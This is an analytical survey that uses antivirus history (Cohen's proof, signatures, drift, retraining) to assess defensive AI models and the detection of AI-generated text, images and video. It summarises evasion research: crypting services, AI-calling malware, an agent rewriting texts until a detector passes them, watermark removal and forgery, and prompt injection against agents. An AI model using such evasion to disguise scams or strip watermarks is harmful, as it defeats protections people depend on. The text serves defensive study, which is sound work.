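Antivirus software is the closest precedent for a defensive assistant. It runs on the user's own computer, checks what arrives, and blocks threats or warns the user. It has faced attackers who adapt to it since the late 1980s, though it targets programs rather than messages. These programs, called malware (malicious software), include viruses, programs that steal passwords, and programs that lock a person's files until they pay. Antivirus is also unusual in that perfect detection has been mathematically proven impossible.

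### Cohen's proof

By the computer scientist Fred Cohen's definition, a virus infects other programs, which means that it inserts a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into them. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D answers "virus" or "not a virus", and it is always right.
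2. An attacker writes a program called CV that contains a copy of D. When CV starts, it runs D on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV stops without infecting anything. CV is then not a virus, so D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is then a virus, so D is wrong again.

Fred Cohen showed that a perfect virus detector can't exist. For any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the detector is wrong either way. Cohen argued that monitoring what programs do doesn't solve the problem, because the same action can be honest or malicious. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into working software, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

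The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector could deal with CV by flagging anything that contains a copy of the detector, which would cause few false alarms because legitimate programs seldom contain one. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses. He also noted that any particular virus is easy to catch once somebody knows it. His example virus wrote 1234567 on the first line of every file it infected, so a defender could refuse to run such files. The attacker could then change the line to 123456. Cohen couldn't predict how this contest would end, and the proof doesn't settle it. The outcome depends on how quickly and easily each side can respond to the other.

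### From signatures to cloud lookups

Early antivirus firms employed a few people to take new malware apart and write signatures, patterns that identify known malware. Cohen had already described a virus that could evade signatures by inserting random statements into each new copy of itself, so that the copies looked different. As the volume of malware grew, the firms added heuristics, automated rules that can recognise a new program by its resemblance to older malware.

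Criminals responded with crypting services, which the online crime blog Krebs on Security (2014) describes. A service scans a customer's malware with all the antivirus products on the market, encrypts the code to change its appearance, and repeats both steps until no product detects it. Some services automatically fetch the malware from the customer's server at set intervals and return a freshly disguised copy. As in Cohen's proof, the attacker consults the detector before acting. According to Krebs on Security, someone who opens an infected attachment in the first 12 to 24 hours of a spam campaign will very probably get no warning.

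Encryption hides a program's code but doesn't change what the program does once it runs. Antivirus makers therefore began to monitor behaviour, such as a program rapidly encrypting all the user's documents. They also replaced periodic signature updates with lookups in online databases built from reports by millions of installations, as Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*. These databases let a product judge a file by its reputation. A program that millions of people run is probably safe, while one that nobody has seen before is suspicious. Malware that changes its code for every victim stands out because each version is rare.

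This last advantage mostly doesn't carry over to messages. Legitimate copies of a word processor are identical, but nearly every honest letter is unique, so a defensive assistant can't treat a message as suspicious just because it is new. It can still check the reputation of things scammers have to reuse, such as phone numbers, websites and bank accounts.

According to Symantec, by 2020 signature scanning accounted for only 10% of the detections on computers running its security products. Network protection, which examines traffic as it reaches the computer, accounted for 70%. Network protection usually gets the first chance to stop an attack, so the 10% doesn't show how much signature scanning would catch alone.

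### What antivirus missed

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus "is dead". He estimated that it missed about 55% of attacks, PBS reported. *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014) reports that Dye soon explained he meant antivirus was not enough by itself. Symantec still earned more than 40% of its revenue from antivirus, but that revenue was falling and the company announced two new premium services for businesses around the same time, so it had a commercial reason to talk down the older product. RedSocks, a Dutch company that also sold malware detection, reported that antivirus missed just over 25% of malicious files in early 2014. The two figures probably count different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show which is more accurate.

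Better evidence exists about zero-day attacks, which were the hardest to catch. These attacks exploit a software flaw before it is publicly known, so no signature for them exists. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used Symantec's records from 11 million computers to find out how long such attacks lasted. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched old download records for each file's first appearance. If a file had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw, the attack was a zero-day.

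"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of Symantec's records from 11 million computers, found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them were used this way. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. The records began only in 2008, so the true durations may be longer. The method also missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year, including some exploited through websites or with self-changing malware. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. An attack on so few people leaves little evidence, as does a scam written for one accountant. But the researchers could recognise these attacks years later because Symantec had kept the records. An assistant that kept its user's old messages could similarly warn her about a stranger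 she had been writing to for weeks, once other victims had reported him.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues measured how well antivirus software protected people in everyday use, with a method borrowed from clinical trials. In 2011 and 2012 they sold laptops at a reduced price to 50 people, who used them at home for four months with a Trend Micro antivirus product installed. Once a month the researchers inspected each laptop with other diagnostic tools and investigated anything suspicious. The product caught 95 threats and missed 20, a catch rate of 83%. Two commercial laboratories had measured rates of 98% and 99% for the same period.

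Sampling error alone could put the true catch rate between about 75% and 88%, and the estimate is less certain still because one person accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. The rate also depends on what counts as a threat. Twelve of the 20 misses were merely unwanted software, and excluding them raises the catch rate to 92%. But the researchers could count only the misses that their own tools revealed, so the true rate may be lower. Trend Micro helped fund the study, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

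The kinds of threats missed matter more for deception than the percentage does. Nineteen of the 20 were browser toolbars and similar add-ons that people had installed without realising it. The other was a fake antivirus program that showed constant warnings. Its user became suspicious when it asked him to register and enter payment details, and he called the researchers. About half of the people with a missed threat on their laptops had noticed nothing odd.

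### Why laboratories report higher scores

Laboratory tests have become more realistic since then. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covers 20 home products and measures whether each threat altered the test computer. Products that raise many false alarms get lower awards. An earlier instalment, AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026), used 200 threats and includes a caution about scores of 100%. The caution is reasonable because a product that misses 1.5% of threats still has about a 5% chance of stopping all 200.

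A larger sample wouldn't remove the main difference between laboratory tests and the field, which is that a laboratory can test only with programs it already knows are malicious. The trial could find unrecognised threats because the researchers inspected the laptops themselves. Laboratories also leave out the user, who may install the toolbar or ignore the warning. *Are They Real?*, a paper that Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues wrote with Microsoft, adds that such tests reveal little about how protection varies with the user's actions and the computer's set-up. Tests of scam detectors on collections of known scams have the same weaknesses.

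### How fast detectors go out of date

Researchers have measured drift more carefully for malware than for almost any other kind of deception. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked why published Android malware detectors scored so well when malware remained a problem. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid.

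They reported F1 scores, which combine precision with the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The usual test shuffles all the apps, trains the detector on nine-tenths of them, and tests it on the rest, so a detector can be trained on a 2016 app and tested on a 2014 one. The training data also usually includes some members of each malware family, which makes their relatives easy to recognise. In this test DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were instead trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, DREBIN's score averaged 0.58 and MaMaDroid's 0.32. DREBIN's precision was still about 75% on average, but it caught only 48% of the malware.

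The mix of apps also inflated published scores. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a collection in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Another error arises when the honest and malicious apps come from different years. The detector may then learn to recognise an app's age, for example from its use of a function that Android introduced only recently. A scam detector could make the same mistake if it were trained on honest emails from 2025 and scams from 2015.

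In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the measurement to 2025 with over a million apps. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The detector that did best on apps from those two years missed about 2% of the malware among them, 51% of malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. The detectors did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018, so the decline wasn't steady.

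The false alarm rate stayed between about 1% and 3% throughout. A user of this detector would have seen no more false warnings than before and might have concluded that it still worked. In the essay detectors that Thorat and Caines tested, drift instead caused false accusations, which people notice quickly. A neglected scam detector could fail either way, depending on whether scams or honest messages change faster.

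Both studies used antivirus products to label apps, counting an app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as benign if none did. Malware that every product missed therefore counted as benign, so neither study can show what the whole industry misses.

### The cost of retraining

Regular retraining prevents much of the decline, but somebody has to establish which new apps are malicious. *TESSERACT* cites an estimate that an average company can examine 80 apps a day by hand. *DRMD* (2025) compares this with an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day. Pendlebury and colleagues tested a less laborious method, in which experts label only the apps the detector classifies with the least confidence, and the detector retrains on those every month. The third column of the table applies the 80-a-day rate to their results.

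| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled over two years | Days of work at 80 a day | DREBIN's average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |

Nine days of labelling produced more than half of the improvement, while labelling every app would have taken longer than the two years the apps covered. DREBIN also reached 0.72 with no new labels when it could skip doubtful apps, but it set aside 10,283 apps that somebody would have had to examine later.

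Windows malware shows a similar pattern. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of updating a detector, with the false alarm rate held at 1%. The detector caught 57% of malware without updates, 87% when experts labelled every new file, and 86% when they labelled a well-chosen 10%. When it trained on its own confident verdicts instead, it caught only 52%, because it learned to repeat its own mistakes. Training on its own verdicts helped only when combined with a small number of expert labels.

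Retraining doesn't fully restore a detector. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that even retrained detectors may perform inconsistently over time. *HYDRA* (2026) presents a new method for detecting Android malware that needs only 50 labels a month. It still misses a median of 39% of the malware, slightly less than an earlier method missed with 400 labels a month.

Scams are probably harder to label than malware. An analyst can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and watch it, but it may take months to find out that an investment offer is a fraud. Even antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable, according to research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite. Their experiments used the stable verdicts without that delay, so a real detector that relied on early verdicts would probably gain less from retraining.

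### Malware that uses AI

In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence group described malware that calls a language model while it runs. One program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini to find new ways to disguise its code, and one version was meant to rewrite itself every hour. PROMPTFLUX seemed to be an experiment, and Google saw no sign that it could yet break into a victim's computer. Russian military hackers had used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It used an openly available model to generate the commands for collecting documents instead of carrying them in its own code.

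Crypting services had already automated the disguising of malware before 2014, so hourly rewriting adds less than it may seem. Malware that depends on an online model also has a new weakness, since network protection can detect its connection and the model's provider can cut it off. PROMPTSTEAL's method is harder for scanners to deal with, because the incriminating commands aren't in the file. Monitoring behaviour still works, since the program eventually has to collect the documents.

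AI could do more harm by making previously unknown software flaws cheaper to find. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices of $5,000 to $500,000 for such a flaw, which may be one reason most of the zero-day attacks they found hit so few computers. If the flaws become cheap, attackers can afford to use them widely. Software makers can run the same searches, as in the contest that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, but their fixes help only once they reach users. An antivirus product's overall score on 200 assorted threats can't show whether it already does worse against malware that AI helped to write.

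### How much other defences contributed

Computers also became harder to infect for reasons unrelated to detection. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) argued that a virus can spread without limit only if people share programs or data, what one person receives can pass on to others, and computers can treat what they receive as instructions. Restricting any of these contains a virus however well it is disguised. Cohen considered only complete isolation provably safe, but it would prevent people from benefiting from one another's work.

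Modern phones apply partial versions of these restrictions. An app store limits where programs come from and can inspect each app once for all users before releasing it. Each app runs in a sandbox, a closed compartment that stops it from infecting other apps in Cohen's sense, which means modifying them. Automatic updates repair flaws, and each repair stops every program that relies on that flaw, whatever its code looks like. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on a flaw increased by a factor of up to 100,000 after its disclosure, which suggests that prompt repairs prevent many infections.

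No clean experiment separates the effects of sandboxes and updates from those of antivirus, but a 2009 comparison gives a rough idea. The security company SurfRight scanned the computers of 107,435 people and found infections on 32% of those with antivirus and 46% of those without, according to Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues. If both groups had met the same threats, a product that blocked 98% of them would have reduced the 46% to about 1%. The comparison is weak, because people often run such a scan when they already suspect an infection, and people with antivirus may behave differently. It still suggests that antivirus alone did much less than its laboratory scores implied, and that sandboxes and updates account for a good part of any large fall in infections since.

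These measures don't stop people from being deceived. AAP's *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* reports that AV-Comparatives found malware on Fab.com, a marketplace for digital assets that its users had good reason to trust. A sandbox wouldn't have protected the man with the fake antivirus program if he had typed in his card number. The nearest equivalent for scams is a restriction on payments, such as the one-day hold in the invented town, which works no matter how persuasive the message is.

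Personal agents may undo some of this progress. Cohen observed that there is no fundamental difference between information that serves as data and information that serves as a program. An ordinary mail app mostly just displays an email, but an agent may act on what the email says. The text can then work as a program again, and prompt injection exploits this.

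## Telling generated content from genuine: proofs and tests

Cohen's proof about viruses relies on a contrived program that runs the detector on itself, but detectors of AI-generated content face a limit even on ordinary items. They depend on differences between generated and genuine material, and a perfect generator would leave none. Text generators were still well short of that in 2026, and the best detectors caught nearly all AI-written text that nobody had tried to disguise. Detectors of generated video did much worse.

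### The limit

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, proved the limit for images, and the same argument covers text, voice and video. If a generator produces every possible item exactly as often as the real world does, no detector can be right more often than someone who always guesses the commoner class. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a share r of all items is genuine and 1 − r is generated. Let p(x) be the probability that a genuine item is x, and q(x) the probability that a generated item is x.
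2. A share r × p(x) of all items are genuine copies of x, and a share (1 − r) × q(x) are generated copies of x. The detector sees only x, so its best choice is the class with the larger share.
3. Adding up the larger shares over every possible x gives the highest accuracy any detector can reach.
4. If q(x) = p(x) for every x, the larger share always belongs to the class that is commoner overall. The total is then r or 1 − r, whichever is larger.

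If 90% of images are genuine, the best possible detector is right 90% of the time, because it calls every image genuine and catches no fakes.

The proof covers only what the detector can examine. The wording of a fake invoice could match that of honest invoices perfectly, but if the scammer also copied the supplier's account number, the money would go to the supplier. An assistant that also checks the account number therefore still has a difference to detect, however good the generator becomes.

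### When the match is close but not perfect

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. For any set of possible texts, a machine-written text and a human-written text each have some chance of falling in the set. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its catch rate therefore can't exceed its false alarm rate by more than TV:

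catch rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, a common measure of detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Plotting the highest possible catch rate against the false alarm rate and measuring the area under the line gives

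AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, no detector can exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more to someone who has to deal with the warnings. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 may miss half of the machine-written texts, or many more, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

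Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better language models imitate people more closely, so TV should shrink and detection should get harder. They found that estimates of TV fell as versions of GPT-2, an early language model, got larger, though they conceded that nobody can measure the true distance precisely. But companies mostly train their chatbots to give good answers rather than to write like a random person, and in late 2026 the leading models still had recognisable styles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That would be impossible if those models all wrote exactly as people do. However, TV also depends on how somebody uses a generator, and a scammer can instruct or train a model to write differently.

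### Many messages from one source

The bound applies to a single text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often examine many texts from the same source, such as all the posts of one social media account, so that small differences add up.

Suppose TV is 0.2, and there is a set of messages that contains 40% of what people write and 60% of what the machine writes. Flagging every message in the set would be useless, because it would wrongly flag 40% of the honest ones. But among 200 independent messages from one sender, about 80 would fall in the set if a person wrote them and about 120 if the machine did. A detector could flag the sender if the count exceeds 100. With n messages, the chance that this rule wrongly flags a person is at most

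e^(−n × TV² / 2)

which here is e^(−4), or 1.8%. The chance that it misses a machine has the same limit. The distance between the two kinds of collection is therefore at least 1 − 2 × 0.018, or 0.96, and the best detector's AUROC is above 0.999.

The number of messages a detector needs grows with 1 / TV². Under Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, about 130 messages are enough for an AUROC of 0.99 if TV is 0.2, and about 530 if TV is 0.1. Longer texts help for the same reason. In one experiment, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports the argument that the original result was too pessimistic because it ignored the number and length of the texts.

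This gives a mail provider an advantage that no assistant can match with a better model. If a scammer sends 200 messages from one account to 200 people, the provider can examine all 200, while each recipient's assistant sees one. At a TV of 0.2, the best possible assistant catches at most 21% of the messages at a 1% false alarm rate, while the provider can identify the sender with an error rate below 2%. Assistants could close the gap by reporting what they see to their maker, but this would reduce their users' privacy somewhat. In a slow fraud, a single assistant may be enough, because a stranger who courts someone for weeks could easily send that person 200 messages.

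The calculation assumes that the messages are independent. Two hundred copies of one template are hardly better evidence of who wrote it than a single copy, although they do show that it was sent in bulk. Chakraborty and colleagues also showed that the detector needs more messages when they depend on one another. A scammer can use 200 accounts instead of one, and the provider then has to link them by other evidence, such as a shared payment account.

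### Tests on text

Desai and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of text detectors. They gave 36,427 documents from 24 public collections to general-purpose AI models with simple written instructions. They then compared the models' answers with those of Pangram 4.1, a recent version of the commercial detector that did well in Thorat and Caines's test. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the wholly AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

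One member of the team works for Pangram Labs, but its product did no better than Google's model, so the comparison doesn't seem to favour the company. The detectors' training data may have included some of the public texts, so the researchers also tested 200 stories newer than that data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also tried 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. The AI models flagged as AI-generated between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classed as human. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

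General models improved quickly at this task, which is the most important finding for defensive assistants. Desai and colleagues asked each model who wrote a text's words and who came up with its ideas. GPT-4o (2024) got both right for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91%. The progress that improves generators has therefore also improved detectors, and an assistant built on a leading model gets a good text detector without extra training. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so the woman with 36,500 messages a year would pay up to about $1,000 to check them all. She would probably pay less, because most of her messages would be shorter than the test documents.

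In smaller tests too, the best commercial detectors rarely mistook human writing for AI output. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by recent models correctly, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first among seven detectors. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, caught more AI-written text than Pangram but also flagged more human writing.

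Research detectors released to the public are less reliable. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 5,000 texts. The paper's own detector did best, catching 64% of generated texts at a 1% false alarm rate. MAGE had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 4% at that false alarm rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice. Other teams also measured lower scores than those first published. Fast-DetectGPT's developers reported an AUROC of 0.99, but three other teams later measured 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46.

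All detectors have trouble with text that a person wrote and AI then edited, partly because nobody agrees on when such text counts as AI-written. One dataset that Desai and colleagues used counts a text as AI prose after an edit that changed about 2% of its words, while Pangram ignores editing below a certain amount. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false alarm rates when only "AI" labels are counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts.

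*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of academic papers. The middle rows of the table below give the results for abstracts written before chatbots existed and then lightly edited by AI. The last row gives the results for AI rewrites that were "humanized", meaning rewritten again to pass as human.

| Material | Detector | Share flagged |
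|---|---|---|
| Texts by people (Desai and colleagues) | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 |
| Texts by people (Desai and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 |
| Wholly AI-written texts (Desai and colleagues) | Either | 97% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram or GPTZero | 0% |
| The same abstracts after light AI editing | Pangram | 64% |
| The same abstracts after light AI editing | GPTZero | 38% |
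| AI rewrites after humanizing | Pangram or GPTZero | under 4% |

This pattern is bad for anyone who hopes to find scams by detecting AI-written text, because scammers have a reason to humanize their messages and honest people don't. Suppose honest people use AI for a quarter of their messages, scammers use it for all of theirs, and the detector catches 97% of AI-written text. If nobody disguises anything, the detector flags 97% of scams and 24% of honest messages, so a flag multiplies the odds of a scam by only 4, compared with 95 for the invented detector in the earlier base-rate example. If scammers humanize their messages, the detector flags 4% of scams and still 24% of honest messages, so a flag divides the odds of a scam by about 6.

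*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year, so a quarter is a reasonable guess for the near future. Hardly anybody would call all of those pages fraudulent.

### Attackers who can see the score

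In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) tested what happens when an attacker can see a detector's scores. They had AI models write short personal texts, such as thank-you letters and apologies, in the style of particular people, and trained a detector to tell these imitations from the people's own writing. Its AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, depending on how AI had been involved. They then took the five imitations by Claude Opus 4.7 that the detector had most confidently marked as machine-written, and gave each to an agent running the same model. The agent rewrote its text 20 times, saw the detector's score on each version, and had to keep the content the same.

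The detector's scores for all five texts fell and were still falling when the test stopped. By then, two texts were classified as human and a third was just short of the threshold. The test used only five texts and a simple detector that its makers didn't update during the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how long a commercial product would hold out. It does show that the attacker needs no special skill, since the agent did the work.

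Sadasivan and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in 2023. When they rewrote each text ten times and kept the version with the best score, one detector's catch rate fell from 100% to 80%, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Even if a company hides the scores, an attacker can still test drafts by seeing which ones the assistant warns about. If it catches 97% of a scammer's drafts and each draft has an independent chance of getting through, he needs about 33 drafts on average to get one past it. At one cent each, those drafts cost about 33 cents, far less than the $5 that the hypothetical scammer in the earlier cost example earns from each message that arrives.

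### Disputed accusations

In May 2026 the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for relying on a chatbot. The accusation failed. Desai and colleagues now argue that Granta's method was only a few months premature.

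Creo and Ranganath describe a "crisis of trust" in detectors. In 2023 news outlets reported that some detectors classed the US Constitution as AI-written. Later work fixed that error, but detectors kept their reputation for being unreliable. Students who fear a false accusation add typos to their essays, simplify their writing, or run their own work through humanizing programs. A professor who gets a result of "95% AI" often can't explain it at a hearing, because most detectors give a number without reasons. Wright (2026) similarly complains in *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?* that the tools are mostly black boxes.

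Detectors are more likely to wrongly flag the writing of some groups, such as non-native English speakers. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which detectors often classed these speakers' English as AI-written because they looked for predictable wording. When the researchers had a language model make the essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though AI had now edited the text.

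Detectors can also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles and found that they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram classified the article as AI-generated and GPTZero classified it as human-written. Anyone about to accuse a journalist based on one detector should therefore run another, although agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence than it looks if they were trained on similar texts.

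Even with the excellent error rates of 2026, a detector can't settle an individual case. A false alarm rate of 0.01% would wrongly accuse ten people for every 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves. A school can check a flagged essay by asking the student for drafts and talking to her about it. A defensive assistant has an easier task, because a mistaken warning to its user usually doesn't accuse anyone publicly.

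### Images and voices

A scam seldom depends on a person having written the text, but a photograph, voice message or video call often persuades people only because it seems to record something real. Detecting generated images, audio and video would therefore help a defensive assistant more than detecting generated text.

Aczel and colleagues trained an image generator on each of 19 collections of small pictures, then trained detectors to tell the generated pictures from the real ones. They measured how varied each collection was by how little a computer could compress it. The detectors did worst on the simplest collections, because the generator had learned those almost perfectly. Small detectors also struggled with the most varied collections, where the generator's mistakes look like natural variety, and did best on those in between. Larger detectors kept most of their accuracy on the varied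 collections. The strongest one, which had already been trained on a large set of photographs, was nearly perfect on most of the 19.

These were favourable conditions, since each detector had been trained on output from the same generator it was tested against. Resolution also made a large difference on a set of medical images, where most detectors did poorly at 32 × 32 pixels and all did very well at 128 × 128. Messaging apps and social networks shrink and compress what people share, so an assistant may get a copy that has lost the details it needs.

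Tests on material from the internet support this. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of fake images, recordings and videos that circulated in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that freely available detectors lost about half of their AUROC on it compared with earlier tests, which left them close to guessing, and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the accuracy figures were markedly lower than the vendors had advertised. In another benchmark, simple reductions in quality defeated most of the freely available image detectors. Both generators and detectors have improved since the 2024 collection was made.

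*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several of the most widely used commercial detection tools on political deepfakes and found large differences between them. BrandWell and Deepfake Detector were notably weaker than the others. The paper also points out cases where it is unclear whether content should count as genuine, such as a real news broadcast that shows a deepfake, or a real photograph with a false caption. A perfect detector would pass the photograph, even though the false caption would still mislead readers.

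Finding no trace of synthesis in the woman's voice message would therefore give her assistant only weak evidence that the message is genuine. A clear sign of synthesis would still be strong evidence of fraud.

### Video

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about new generators. The team collected 271 real clips of one person speaking, in settings such as interviews and official statements, and made 2,420 matching fakes with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces.

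The detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier set of fakes, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new ones. When set to make both kinds of error equally often, the best detector missed 36% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 36% of the real videos. Some detectors did worse than guessing on particular generators because they consistently rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

This is the same drift that *TESSERACT* measured in malware detectors, but newer training data only partly cured it. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one generator at a time and tested it on all seven:

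| Training videos | AUROC on Grok Imagine 1.0 | AUROC on Veo 3.1 | AUROC on Kling 3.0 | Average over all generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face manipulations from 2019 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training on HunyuanVideo made the detector very good at recognising fakes from two generators that were not in its training data, but did not improve its detection of fakes from Kling. Training on LTX made it worse on average. Nobody could have predicted from the table's first row which generator would be the most useful to train on. A defender would presumably train on all of them, but the detector might still miss fakes from the next generator released.

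People did no better. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 53% of the fakes and 76% of the real clips. One method of using LTX, which starts from a still of the real video, produced fakes as convincing as real footage: the volunteers called 25% of them fake, compared with 24% of the real clips. Yet three of the detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on the same fakes, so they were using traces that people can't see. An assistant could therefore help with a video that would fool its user.

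The clips were silent and five seconds long, so they lacked evidence that a longer call would provide, such as whether the lips match the speech. The researchers tested only published detectors, not commercial ones. The figures are good evidence that a detector fails on new generators if nobody maintains it, but they don't show how well a company could detect fakes if it had fresh examples.

### Watermarks

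If generators marked their output with a watermark, a hidden pattern, detectors wouldn't have to search for accidental traces. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern.

In text, a watermark has to be in the choice of words. The method that Sadasivan and colleagues tested works like this:

1. Before the model chooses each word, a secret key and the previous word determine which of the possible next words are on a "green list".
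2. The model favours green words, but can choose others where the sentence needs them.
3. Someone with the key can work out the lists again and count the green words. A person who knows nothing about the lists uses them only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose half of all words are green at each step and the model picks a green one 70% of the time. In 300 words, a person would use about 150 green words and the model about 210, a difference that chance almost never produces. In a 20-word text message, the model would use about 14, and a person would use at least that many about 6% of the time. In terms of the earlier bound, a watermark increases TV, but by less when the message is short.

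Rewriting watermarked text removes much of the pattern. Sadasivan and colleagues tested passages of about 300 words or word fragments, and the watermark detector initially caught 99.8% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. After another language model had rewritten the passages once, the detector caught 81% or 55%, depending on the rewriting model. After five rounds, it caught less than 20%. In one test, an attacker who could also consult the detector and choose the best version cut the detection rate to 4%. Human raters found that most of the rewritten passages kept their meaning. The models were small and the watermark was an early one, so current systems may resist rewriting better.

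Researchers forged a watermark by sending a model a million queries and estimating the green lists (the words the watermark favors next) for 181 common words. They then built a tool that helped a person write sentences that the detector attributed to the model. A watermark is still fairly good evidence that an item came from a particular generator, but an attacker may be able to plant one to discredit an honest message.

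### Signed records

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A camera or editing program that supports it records what made the file and any later changes. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash. As with a bank's signed email, a valid signature shows only who vouches for the file.

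A C2PA record is detailed but easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites and messaging apps discard it when they compress an upload. A watermark carries much less information but is part of the picture, so it can survive cropping and compression. The two methods therefore complement each other. *AI Content Detection via Watermarking Hits 95%* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind began combining SynthID watermarks with C2PA records for images and audio in May 2026.

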